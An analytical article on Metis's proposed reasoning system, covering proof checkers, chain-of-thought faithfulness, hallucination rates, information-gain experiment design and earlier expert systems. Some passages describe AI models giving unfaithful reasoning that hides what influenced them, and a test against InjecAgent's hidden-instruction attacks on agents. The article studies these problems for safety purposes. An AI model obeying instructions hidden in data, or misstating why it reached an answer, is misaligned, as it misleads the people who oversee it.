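In mathematics, a program called a proof checker can check each step of an argument. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from a definition, an axiom or an earlier step. For example, the sum of two even numbers is even. An even number is twice a whole number, so the two numbers can be written as 2*a* and 2*b*. Their sum is 2*a* + 2*b* = 2(*a* + *b*), which is also twice a whole number. In Lean, a widely used checker, a user writes these steps in a formal language, and the program rejects the proof if any step is missing or wrong.

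The checker doesn't use the chain of thought, so the formal proof of the invariant subspace result would be just as valid if the model had written nonsense about how it found the counterexample. For formal proofs like this one, Graepel's claim that nobody can audit an LLM's reasoning is wrong in the sense that matters most, because anyone can check every step of the argument the model produced.

People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intend. If someone defines "even" incorrectly, Lean will accept a proof about the wrong numbers. The definitions and the final statement are usually far shorter than the proof, so there is less to check. A correct proof may also leave mathematicians without much understanding of why the result is true. Angjelin Hila, a doctoral student at the University of Texas at Austin, raises this problem in *The Twin LLM-Induced Problem* (Research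 Communities by Springer Nature, 2026) and calls AI proofs certified by Lean the sharpest case of it.

Medicine has no such checker. Suppose an LLM recommends 1,050 mg of a drug for a 70 kg patient, at 15 mg per kilogram. A program can check the multiplication and confirm that the guideline exists and contains that dose. It can't easily determine whether the recorded weight is three years out of date, or whether the guideline suits this patient. Engineering has the same difficulty. A simulation can show that a bridge will carry a given load, but an engineer has to decide whether the load is realistic.

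Some researchers have tried to extend what a computer can check. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which an LLM translates a question into a program and ordinary software runs it. The steps are faithful by design because the program produces the answer. The translation can still be wrong, and many open-ended questions can't be translated into a program.

The sociologist Harry Collins makes a similar distinction in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*. He accepts that computers can discover things in closed domains, such as games with fixed rules or data that people have already cleaned. In the 1980s, a program called BACON was said to have rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion, but it worked from data that already fitted them. Deciding what counts as data is a large part of science, and Collins thinks AI will never make a genuine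 scientific discovery without taking part in the scientific community. That "never" seems too strong after the results of 2026, but his distinction does help explain why success in mathematics may not carry over to a hospital.

Hallucinations are a more immediate problem where nobody can check an answer automatically. OpenAI reported in April 2025 that its o3 model hallucinated on 33% of the questions in PersonQA, a test of facts about public figures, up from 16% for the earlier o1. In November 2025 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis introduced AA-Omniscience, a set of 6,000 difficult factual questions. Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered about 53% correctly and had a hallucination rate of 88%, meaning that it gave a wrong answer to 88% of the questions it didn't answer correctly, rather than a partial answer or none.

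The 88% rate covers only the questions the model failed to answer correctly. It gave wrong answers to about 41% of all the questions and mostly declined to answer another 6%. Newer models have replaced all three, so these rates are a poor guide to the models on sale in December 2026. They do show that a model can answer many questions correctly and still rarely decline the ones it can't answer, which is close to Graepel's complaint about the missing epistemic state.

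Philosophers are also working on when people can rely on systems they don't understand. In *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, Beisbart (2026) treats it as an open question whether AI outputs can justify beliefs. A good track record might justify them. Doctors prescribe paracetamol because trials and long experience show what it does, although pharmacologists still argue about how it works. A hospital could similarly test an LLM on past cases with known outcomes.

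Such tests need to be large. If an LLM makes no serious errors in 1,000 cases, statisticians can be 95% confident only that its true error rate is below about 0.3%. At that rate, an LLM used for 100,000 patients a year could still make 300 serious errors. An auditor can also learn little from a track record about what went wrong in a particular case, which is what Graepel wants an audit to reveal.

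The hint experiments suggest also checking whether an LLM's answer changes when part of its input is removed. Suppose a family doctor's letter mentions gallstones, and this makes an LLM more likely to diagnose them. The chain of thought may cite real symptoms and studies but leave out both the letter and the evidence against gallstones. A reader could verify every sentence and still miss these omissions. If the hospital removes the letter and the diagnosis changes, the letter probably mattered, even if the chain of thought doesn't mention it.

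This gets harder with more documents, because they can have a combined effect. Ten documents have 1,024 possible combinations. Testing them all would cost about $7 at 0.7 cents an answer, a plausible price for an open-weight model. That is cheap for a cancer diagnosis, but someone would still have to interpret the results.

Graepel told Butcher that when an agent misbehaves, investigators have only its chain of thought, which doesn't fully explain its decisions. This is a little too strong, because they normally also have a log of the files it opened and the commands it ran, so they can establish what it did even if they can't establish why. Bowen Baker and colleagues, whose work Young discusses, also argue that a chain of thought can help people spot bad behaviour even when it isn't an exact account of the computation.

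Graepel's strongest claim, in the white paper as Constantin quotes it, is that there is "a significant set of problems that no amount of scaling can solve". Young's results give this some support, because he found almost no relationship between a model's size and its faithfulness. But they give less support to the argument for a new architecture. Two of the models he tested, QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, have about the same number of weights, but their faithfulness rates were 56.3% and 81.0%. He attributes differences like this mainly to how developers train their models. This finding is tentative because he compared only 12 models, but it suggests that the large laboratories could make their models' chains of thought considerably more faithful without giving up LLMs.

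## The system Metis proposes to build

Metis set out its design in its white paper, *The Age of Reasoning*, after Graepel had sketched similar ideas in his magazine article. Constantin describes a component, separate from the explicit record of beliefs and evidence, that judges new claims. The system would choose each step by how much it reduces uncertainty.

Graepel told Butcher to think of this as "a generalisation of AlphaGo". AlphaGo's record was a search tree of positions on a Go board. A general system has to record claims about anything from enzymes to aircraft parts, and no set of rules determines which of them are true.

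### The parts and how they fit together

The record is the system's epistemic state. According to Sina Tech's summary of the article, Graepel wants it to show what the system has confirmed, what remains doubtful, what it has ruled out and which questions are still open. The table gives a hypothetical example of such a record for a laboratory trying to find out why its cell cultures keep dying.

| Entry | Status | Confidence | Evidence |
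|---|---|---|---|
| The incubator holds 37 °C | Confirmed | 98% | Temperature log for 14 days |
| The liquid that feeds the cells is contaminated | In doubt | 50% | Deaths began after a new delivery |
| The incubator's carbon dioxide sensor is faulty | In doubt | 50% | Last calibration was two years ago |
| Someone used the wrong liquid | Ruled out | Under 1% | Barcode scans of every bottle |
| Do the same cells survive in another incubator? | Open | – | None yet |

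Graepel defines reasoning as a series of actions that change this record. The system might draw a conclusion from existing entries, for example that heat did not kill the cells. It might split the problem into separate questions about the liquid, the gas and the handling. He considers the most important action to be choosing the next question, calculation or experiment.

He acknowledges that this is much harder than Go, which has a visible board and fixed rules. In the laboratory, information is incomplete, there are thousands of possible next steps, and the result of each is uncertain.

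LLMs have a large part in the design. Graepel wants them to suggest ways of attacking a problem, write code to operate other software, and help assess whether the evidence supports a claim. Metis would still depend on the technology its founders criticise, but the system would treat an LLM's output only as a suggestion until it had checked it.

The judge is separate from the components that make suggestions. It checks their suggestions and changes the record only when the evidence is good enough. If two flasks died after a technician opened a new bottle, an LLM might write a persuasive paragraph blaming the bottle. The judge would have to account for how often two flasks die anyway, and might raise the confidence in contamination only from 50% to 60%.

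According to Sina Tech, Graepel expects such a system to accumulate certified knowledge and to learn from its past reasoning which strategies work. He calls the scheme the scientific method on steroids.

Graepel also accepts that the design is broadly "neuro-symbolic". Neuro-symbolic AI combines neural networks with symbolic methods, which apply rules to explicit statements. The networks can handle messy language and images, and people can inspect the statements. Others made similar arguments before Metis launched. d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, recommended reusing symbolic knowledge to make AI more reliable, instead of adding ever more computing power.

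### Hintikka's model of inquiry

The white paper's approach to choosing the next step draws on Jaakko Hintikka, a Finnish philosopher and logician who died in 2015. Hintikka described inquiry as a game between an inquirer and a source of answers, which he often called Nature. The source could be an experiment, a witness or a reference book.

The inquirer starts with some premises and wants to reach a conclusion. On each turn, the inquirer either deduces something from the premises or asks a question, whose answer becomes a new premise. Some questions can be asked only after something else is established, as "Who stole the horse?" requires first establishing that someone stole it.

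Hintikka liked to use Sherlock Holmes as an example. In the story "Silver Blaze", a racehorse disappears from its stable at night. Two questions help solve the case: whether there was a dog in the stable (there was) and whether it barked (it did not). Dogs usually bark at strangers, so Holmes deduces that the dog knew the person who took the horse. Each deduction is easy once the answers are available, but it was hard to think of asking about the dog.

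The rules of the game determine which moves the inquirer may make, but a person can know how every chess piece moves and still play badly. Hintikka therefore treated strategy as a separate subject. Moiseeva (2021) makes a similar division in *Интеррогативная эпистемология Я. Хинтикки и перспективы ее применения в исследовании искусственного интеллекта*, which applies his theory to AI. In her view, the theory provides a way to model an agent's cognitive operations, and strategic reasoning is a separate task.

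Hintikka also let the inquirer "bracket" a doubtful answer, setting it aside along with anything that depends on it. Metis wants its judge to do something similar. But a computer that has to choose among a thousand possible questions also needs a way to compare them.

### How to choose an experiment

The standard way is to calculate each question's expected information gain. The mathematics comes from Claude Shannon's information theory, and the statistician Dennis Lindley applied it to experiments in 1956. The example below shows the general calculation, but Metis's own method may differ.

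If there are two hypotheses and one has probability *p*, the uncertainty in bits is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* × log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) × log₂(1 − *p*)

This is 1 bit when the hypotheses are equally likely, 0.47 bits when one of them has a probability of 90%, and zero when the answer is certain. The expected information gain is the present uncertainty minus the average uncertainty after the result:

gain = *H*(now) − Σ *P*(result) × *H*(after that result)

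The laboratory thinks contamination and a faulty sensor are equally likely. It can send the liquid to specialists, whose test is right 90% of the time, or have a technician look at it under an ordinary microscope, which is right 60% of the time. After the specialists' test, the laboratory will be 90% sure of one hypothesis or the other, so its uncertainty will fall from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, a gain of 0.53 bits.

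| Test | Right | Expected gain | Cost | Gain per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 90% | 0.53 bits | 10 | 0.05 |
| Microscope | 60% | 0.03 bits | 0.2 | 0.15 |

The microscope gives nearly three times as much information per unit of cost as the specialists' test. The technician could look 50 times for the price of one specialists' test. If the errors were independent, the 50 looks would together give about 0.73 bits, more than the specialists' test gives.

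But the errors may well not be independent. If the contaminant is too small for the microscope, all 50 looks will miss it, and the last 49 will add no information. Asking an LLM the same question 50 times has this problem too, because its mistakes tend to repeat. A system that treated those answers as independent would become confident on very little evidence, and would sometimes be wrong.

Looking only one step ahead can also fail. Suppose a medical trial labels its two groups X and Y, and a sealed key shows which group received the drug. Neither the key nor the finding that group X did better gives any information about the drug on its own, but together they show whether it helped. A system that considered only the immediate gain would give comparing the groups and opening the key a score of zero each, and do neither.

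The system faces a further difficulty if it learns from its own scores. According to Sina Tech, the judge scores each action by how much uncertainty it resolves. Suppose the laboratory is 90% sure of contamination, and a test that is right 90% of the time points to the sensor instead. The probability of contamination falls to 50%, so the uncertainty rises from 0.47 bits to 1 bit, even though the laboratory has learned something important.

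Over many tests, such cases average out, provided that the system's confidence is accurate. An overconfident system gets scores that are too high. If it treats the specialists' test as right 99% of the time, it will record a gain of 0.92 bits instead of 0.53. Metis would have to compare the system's confidence with what later turned out to be true. Otherwise, it could end up training the system to be overconfident.

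### How an audited record can still be wrong

Suppose the specialists' test detects contamination in 90% of contaminated samples. The record also assumes a false-positive rate of 10%, meaning that the test wrongly reports contamination in 10% of clean samples. The laboratory started at 50%, so after a positive result its belief in contamination should be

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1) = 90%

Now suppose that the test reacts to a harmless ingredient in this particular liquid, so that the true false-positive rate is 40%. The belief should then be

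0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.4) = 69%

An auditor could check every line of the record and find nothing wrong, because the calculation follows correctly from the number the system had. More evidence of the same kind doesn't help much. After three independent positive results, the record would show a 1 in 730 chance that the liquid is clean, when the correct figure would be about 1 in 12.

The explicit record makes this error easier to repair. Someone still has to discover the true rate, probably by testing samples they know are clean, but they can then change one number, and software can recalculate every conclusion that depended on it.

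### Turning text into claims

Most scientific knowledge is in prose, so the system has to turn sentences into entries. Suppose a trial finds that 20 mg of a drug lowered blood pressure in men over 60. If an LLM records this as "the drug lowers blood pressure", the entry leaves out the dose and the patients' sex and age. Or a small trial might find "no significant effect", which often means only that it had too few patients to detect one. An LLM could easily record this as "the drug has no effect". Even if all the later reasoning is valid, it might then rest on a claim that no scientist made.

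Vague entries are often wrong. Metis could make them more reliable by adding detail, but detailed entries rarely match a new question, so this would reduce the savings it hopes to make by reusing knowledge. An entry about men over 60 who take 20 mg, for example, answers far fewer new questions than a general one.

### When the judge is a neural network

Graepel wants LLMs to help assess evidence, so the judge will probably use one for at least some of its work. To see how good the judge has to be, suppose an LLM proposes 1,000 claims about a hard problem, half of them false, and the judge accepts 95% of the true ones.

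If the judge also rejects 90% of the false claims, the record will contain 475 true claims and 50 false ones, so about 10% of it will be wrong. If the judge learned from much the same text as the LLM and shares its mistakes, it might reject only half of the false claims. The record would then contain 250 false claims, or 34% of the total, but would look as tidy as the first.

Experiments and proof checkers don't share an LLM's blind spots, so the judge should use them wherever it can. But customers would most want a trustworthy judge for the remaining claims, which only another neural network can assess.

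It also matters whether the record determines the answer. Quanta Magazine reported a study in which researchers removed half the steps from models' chains of thought and performance barely suffered. If Metis used an LLM to draw a conclusion from the record, that conclusion might likewise not depend on every entry. The record would then be more orderly than a chain of thought but have the same problem of faithfulness. Metis could avoid this by having ordinary software calculate the conclusion from the entries, when that is possible. Otherwise, it could test for the problem by deleting entries and checking whether the answer changes.

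### When nobody has thought of the right answer

Suppose the cells are dying because a new brand of plastic flask releases a toxic chemical, and neither the liquid nor the sensor is to blame. The laboratory runs ten tests, each of which should be right 90% of the time. Six point to the liquid and four to the sensor. The usual calculation puts the odds that the liquid is contaminated at 81 to 1, or a probability of 98.8%.

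Both hypotheses fit the results badly. If the liquid were the cause, about nine of the ten tests should have pointed to it, and the chance of six or fewer doing so would be only 1.3%. The calculation doesn't show this because it compares the two hypotheses only with each other.

One remedy is to include "some other cause" as a hypothesis. Suppose it starts with a probability of 10% and implies that each test is equally likely to point either way. After the same ten results, its probability is about 80%. This is a great improvement because the system can now detect that its list of causes is probably incomplete, but it can't identify the flasks as the cause until a person or an LLM suggests them.

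For example, doctors for decades mostly blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. No experiment designed to choose between those two causes would have revealed that a bacterium causes most ulcers, as Barry Marshall and Robin Warren argued in the 1980s. Collins thinks the difficulty goes deeper, because scientists sometimes have to invent new language before they can describe the right answer. LLMs may be quite good at suggesting hypotheses that combine known ideas, such as the idea that flasks can release chemicals. It is less clear how the judge should treat a hypothesis that uses terms its record doesn't yet contain.

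### Systems that already worked this way

Researchers built programs with explicit beliefs long before LLMs. In the 1970s, MYCIN at Stanford recommended antibiotics by applying several hundred rules, each with a measure of certainty. Doctors could ask why it had requested a piece of information, and it would display the relevant rule. In a 1979 evaluation, outside specialists rated 65% of its treatments acceptable, a higher share than for any of the five Stanford specialists they also assessed. MYCIN never entered routine use. One lasting difficulty with such programs was that experts had to write and update the rules by hand.

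In 1979, Jon Doyle of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described a truth maintenance system, which stores the reasons for each belief. If an assumption turns out false, the system withdraws every conclusion that has no other support. In the laboratory's record, barcode scans rule out the possibility that the wrong liquid was used. If the scanner proved faulty, a truth maintenance system would automatically reopen that question.

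Philosophers and logicians worked on the same problem in general terms. In 1985, Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published rules for how a consistent set of beliefs should change. Suppose the laboratory believes that its supplier's bottles are always clean and that a certain bottle came from the supplier. If it then learns that the bottle was contaminated before anyone opened it, it must give up at least one of those beliefs.

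Their theory keeps as many of the old beliefs as possible. Logic alone doesn't determine which beliefs to drop, so the laboratory also needs to rank them by how firmly it holds each one. The original theory always accepts the new information, but Metis's judge is more like later versions, which can reject it.

Choosing experiments by information gain isn't new either. In 1987, Johan de Kleer and Brian Williams described a program that diagnosed faulty electronic circuits. It kept track of which combinations of broken parts could explain the measurements so far, assigned each a probability, and chose the next measurement it expected to remove the most uncertainty. The program had most of what Metis proposes, but it needed an exact model of how every part behaved.

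Ross King and colleagues went further in 2004 with a robot that formed hypotheses about the genetics of yeast, chose experiments and carried them out. Its method of choosing cost a third as much as always picking the cheapest experiment, and a hundredth as much as picking at random. This is good evidence that choosing experiments carefully can save a lot of money, at least when scientists have already put the relevant biology in a form a computer can use.

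LLMs could remove much of that work, since they can read a paper and propose entries in seconds. This is the best reason to think an old idea might succeed now. But MYCIN's rules came from specialists who had thought about them. LLMs propose entries far faster than specialists can check them, so the judge has to check the rest.

### What others are building

In recent work, researchers disagree about what an explicit system should do with contradictions, which are common in science because studies often conflict. In classical logic, a single contradiction makes every statement provable. Suppose a record contains both "the drug works" and "the drug does not work". The first statement implies that either the drug works or the Earth is flat. The second rules out that the drug works, so it follows that the Earth is flat.

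*Beyond Prediction*, a theoretical design from 2025, requires the system to detect and resolve every contradiction. It explicitly rejects paraconsistent logics, which let a program keep reasoning sensibly despite a contradiction. Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2025) use such a logic and connect it to an LLM, which assesses separately whether it can verify each statement and whether it can refute it. A statement can therefore be supported, refuted, both or neither.

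The second approach seems better suited to medicine, where the results of two good trials may conflict for years. "Neither" also gives the system a natural way to mark an open question.

A commercial product already separates suggestions from judgments. In September 2026, TypeSafe AI opened early access to Jev, a model that answers narrow questions, such as yes-or-no questions, with a probability instead of text. Tech Trenches' *The First AI Model That Scared Me Can’t Write a Sentence* describes unofficial software in which an LLM proposes an action, Jev answers questions about it, and ordinary code determines what to do.

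One engineer tested Jev on 1,105 cases from InjecAgent, a set of attacks that hide instructions in the data an agent reads. The software acted only when Jev's confidence was at least 90%. That covered 41.1% of the cases, or about 454, and Jev was right in all of those. The result is encouraging for a judge that can decline to decide, but it leaves most cases to a person or a slower check. With a sample this size, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.7%.

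In a separate test on 130 computer commands, the false positive rate fell from 14.5% to 1.8% when the engineer split one vague judgment into several precise questions. Tech Trenches notes that nobody ran the same software with a conventional classifier or an LLM in Jev's place, so Jev may account for only part of the improvement. TypeSafe says that Jev is less accurate on questions that need several steps, which is a serious limitation for judging scientific arguments.

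On 8 October, the Dutch company GreenPT released a competitor to Jev that is also called Metis, as IO+'s *Dutch AI model Metis takes on US giants in automated decisions* (2026) reported. It is a different product from the one Metis Reasoning proposes to build.

Other companies work in areas where a computer can check the results. Imandra sells an agent that uses LLMs to help translate programs into formal models, then checks important properties with symbolic reasoning. Logos Research, a spinout from Imperial College London, wants to prove that AI-written code is correct, for uses such as algorithmic trading, according to Silverman's *Logos Research plans to make AI reasoning trustworthy in high-stakes environments*.

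Hiverge, a company in Cambridge, uses AI agents to propose algorithms, then tests the algorithms and keeps the best. Two of its founders came from DeepMind, where they helped pioneer this kind of search. Tech.eu's *Ex-DeepMind researchers get Nvidia and Plural backing for UK AI startup Hiverge* (2026) reported on 3 December that the company had raised $40 million. Like Metis, it has 12 people, but it also has customers. For Airbus, it improved the algorithms that observation satellites use to plan which images to take.

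Running an algorithm shows how fast it is and how good its results are, so Hiverge doesn't need a general theory of evidence. Noeri, a startup founded by two Stanford professors, says its AI can form hypotheses and run experiments, but it relies on people instead to approve every change the AI makes to a company's workflow. Human review is slow and expensive, but customers already know roughly how far to trust people's judgment.

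Explicit records, separate judges and information gain all existed before Metis, and several companies already combine LLMs with some kind of check. The new part would be a judge that works on ordinary scientific and medical evidence, across many subjects, when no program can check the answer by running or proving it. Neither Metis nor any of these companies has shown such a judge.

### The prototype and its uses

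Graepel told Butcher in October that Metis had "a prototype that can reason about PhD-level scientific problems". The company has not published how many scientists tested the prototype, what they asked it or how often it was right.

"PhD-level" is also a low standard for a new system in 2026. A common test of this ability is GPQA, a set of difficult science questions written by specialists. Google reported in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered about 92% of the questions in its hardest subset. To stand out, Metis would have to show that its prototype can identify its own wrong answers, or that scientists can find its mistakes faster than an LLM's.

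Science is probably the easiest of Metis's three target fields, because a laboratory can often run another experiment and a wrong hypothesis usually wastes only time and materials. The cell-culture problem is typical of what a biotechnology company might pay to solve.

In medicine, the ability to control access to knowledge could be as valuable as the reasoning. A hospital might let a psychiatrist's assistant use a patient's psychiatric notes but hide them from other staff. Even with the notes hidden, a warning about a drug could reveal that the patient takes an antidepressant. A record linking each conclusion to its evidence would let software hide the warning's source too, or show the warning only to the doctor who prescribes the drug. Such a rule is much harder to enforce on knowledge in an LLM's weights.

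Graepel makes a similar argument about agents. He thinks they can't have reliable guardrails while they work only with tokens. With an explicit record, a company could forbid an agent to pay an invoice unless the record contains a confirmed approval. The rule would be easy to enforce, but a fraudster would then try to get the judge to accept a forged approval.

Graepel told Butcher that "robotics is a reasoning problem" because a machine has to understand its surroundings and assess what its actions will do. A warehouse robot that can't tell whether a box is stable can look from another angle before lifting it. That look is a small experiment with an expected information gain. But if the box starts to fall, the robot has only a fraction of a second to react, which is too little time to weigh evidence. A robot built this way would probably need a fast neural network for movement and the slower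 reasoning system for planning.

By early December, Metis had published no benchmarks. It had also announced no outside tests of the "industry-hardened" version, which Graepel expects between January and April 2027.
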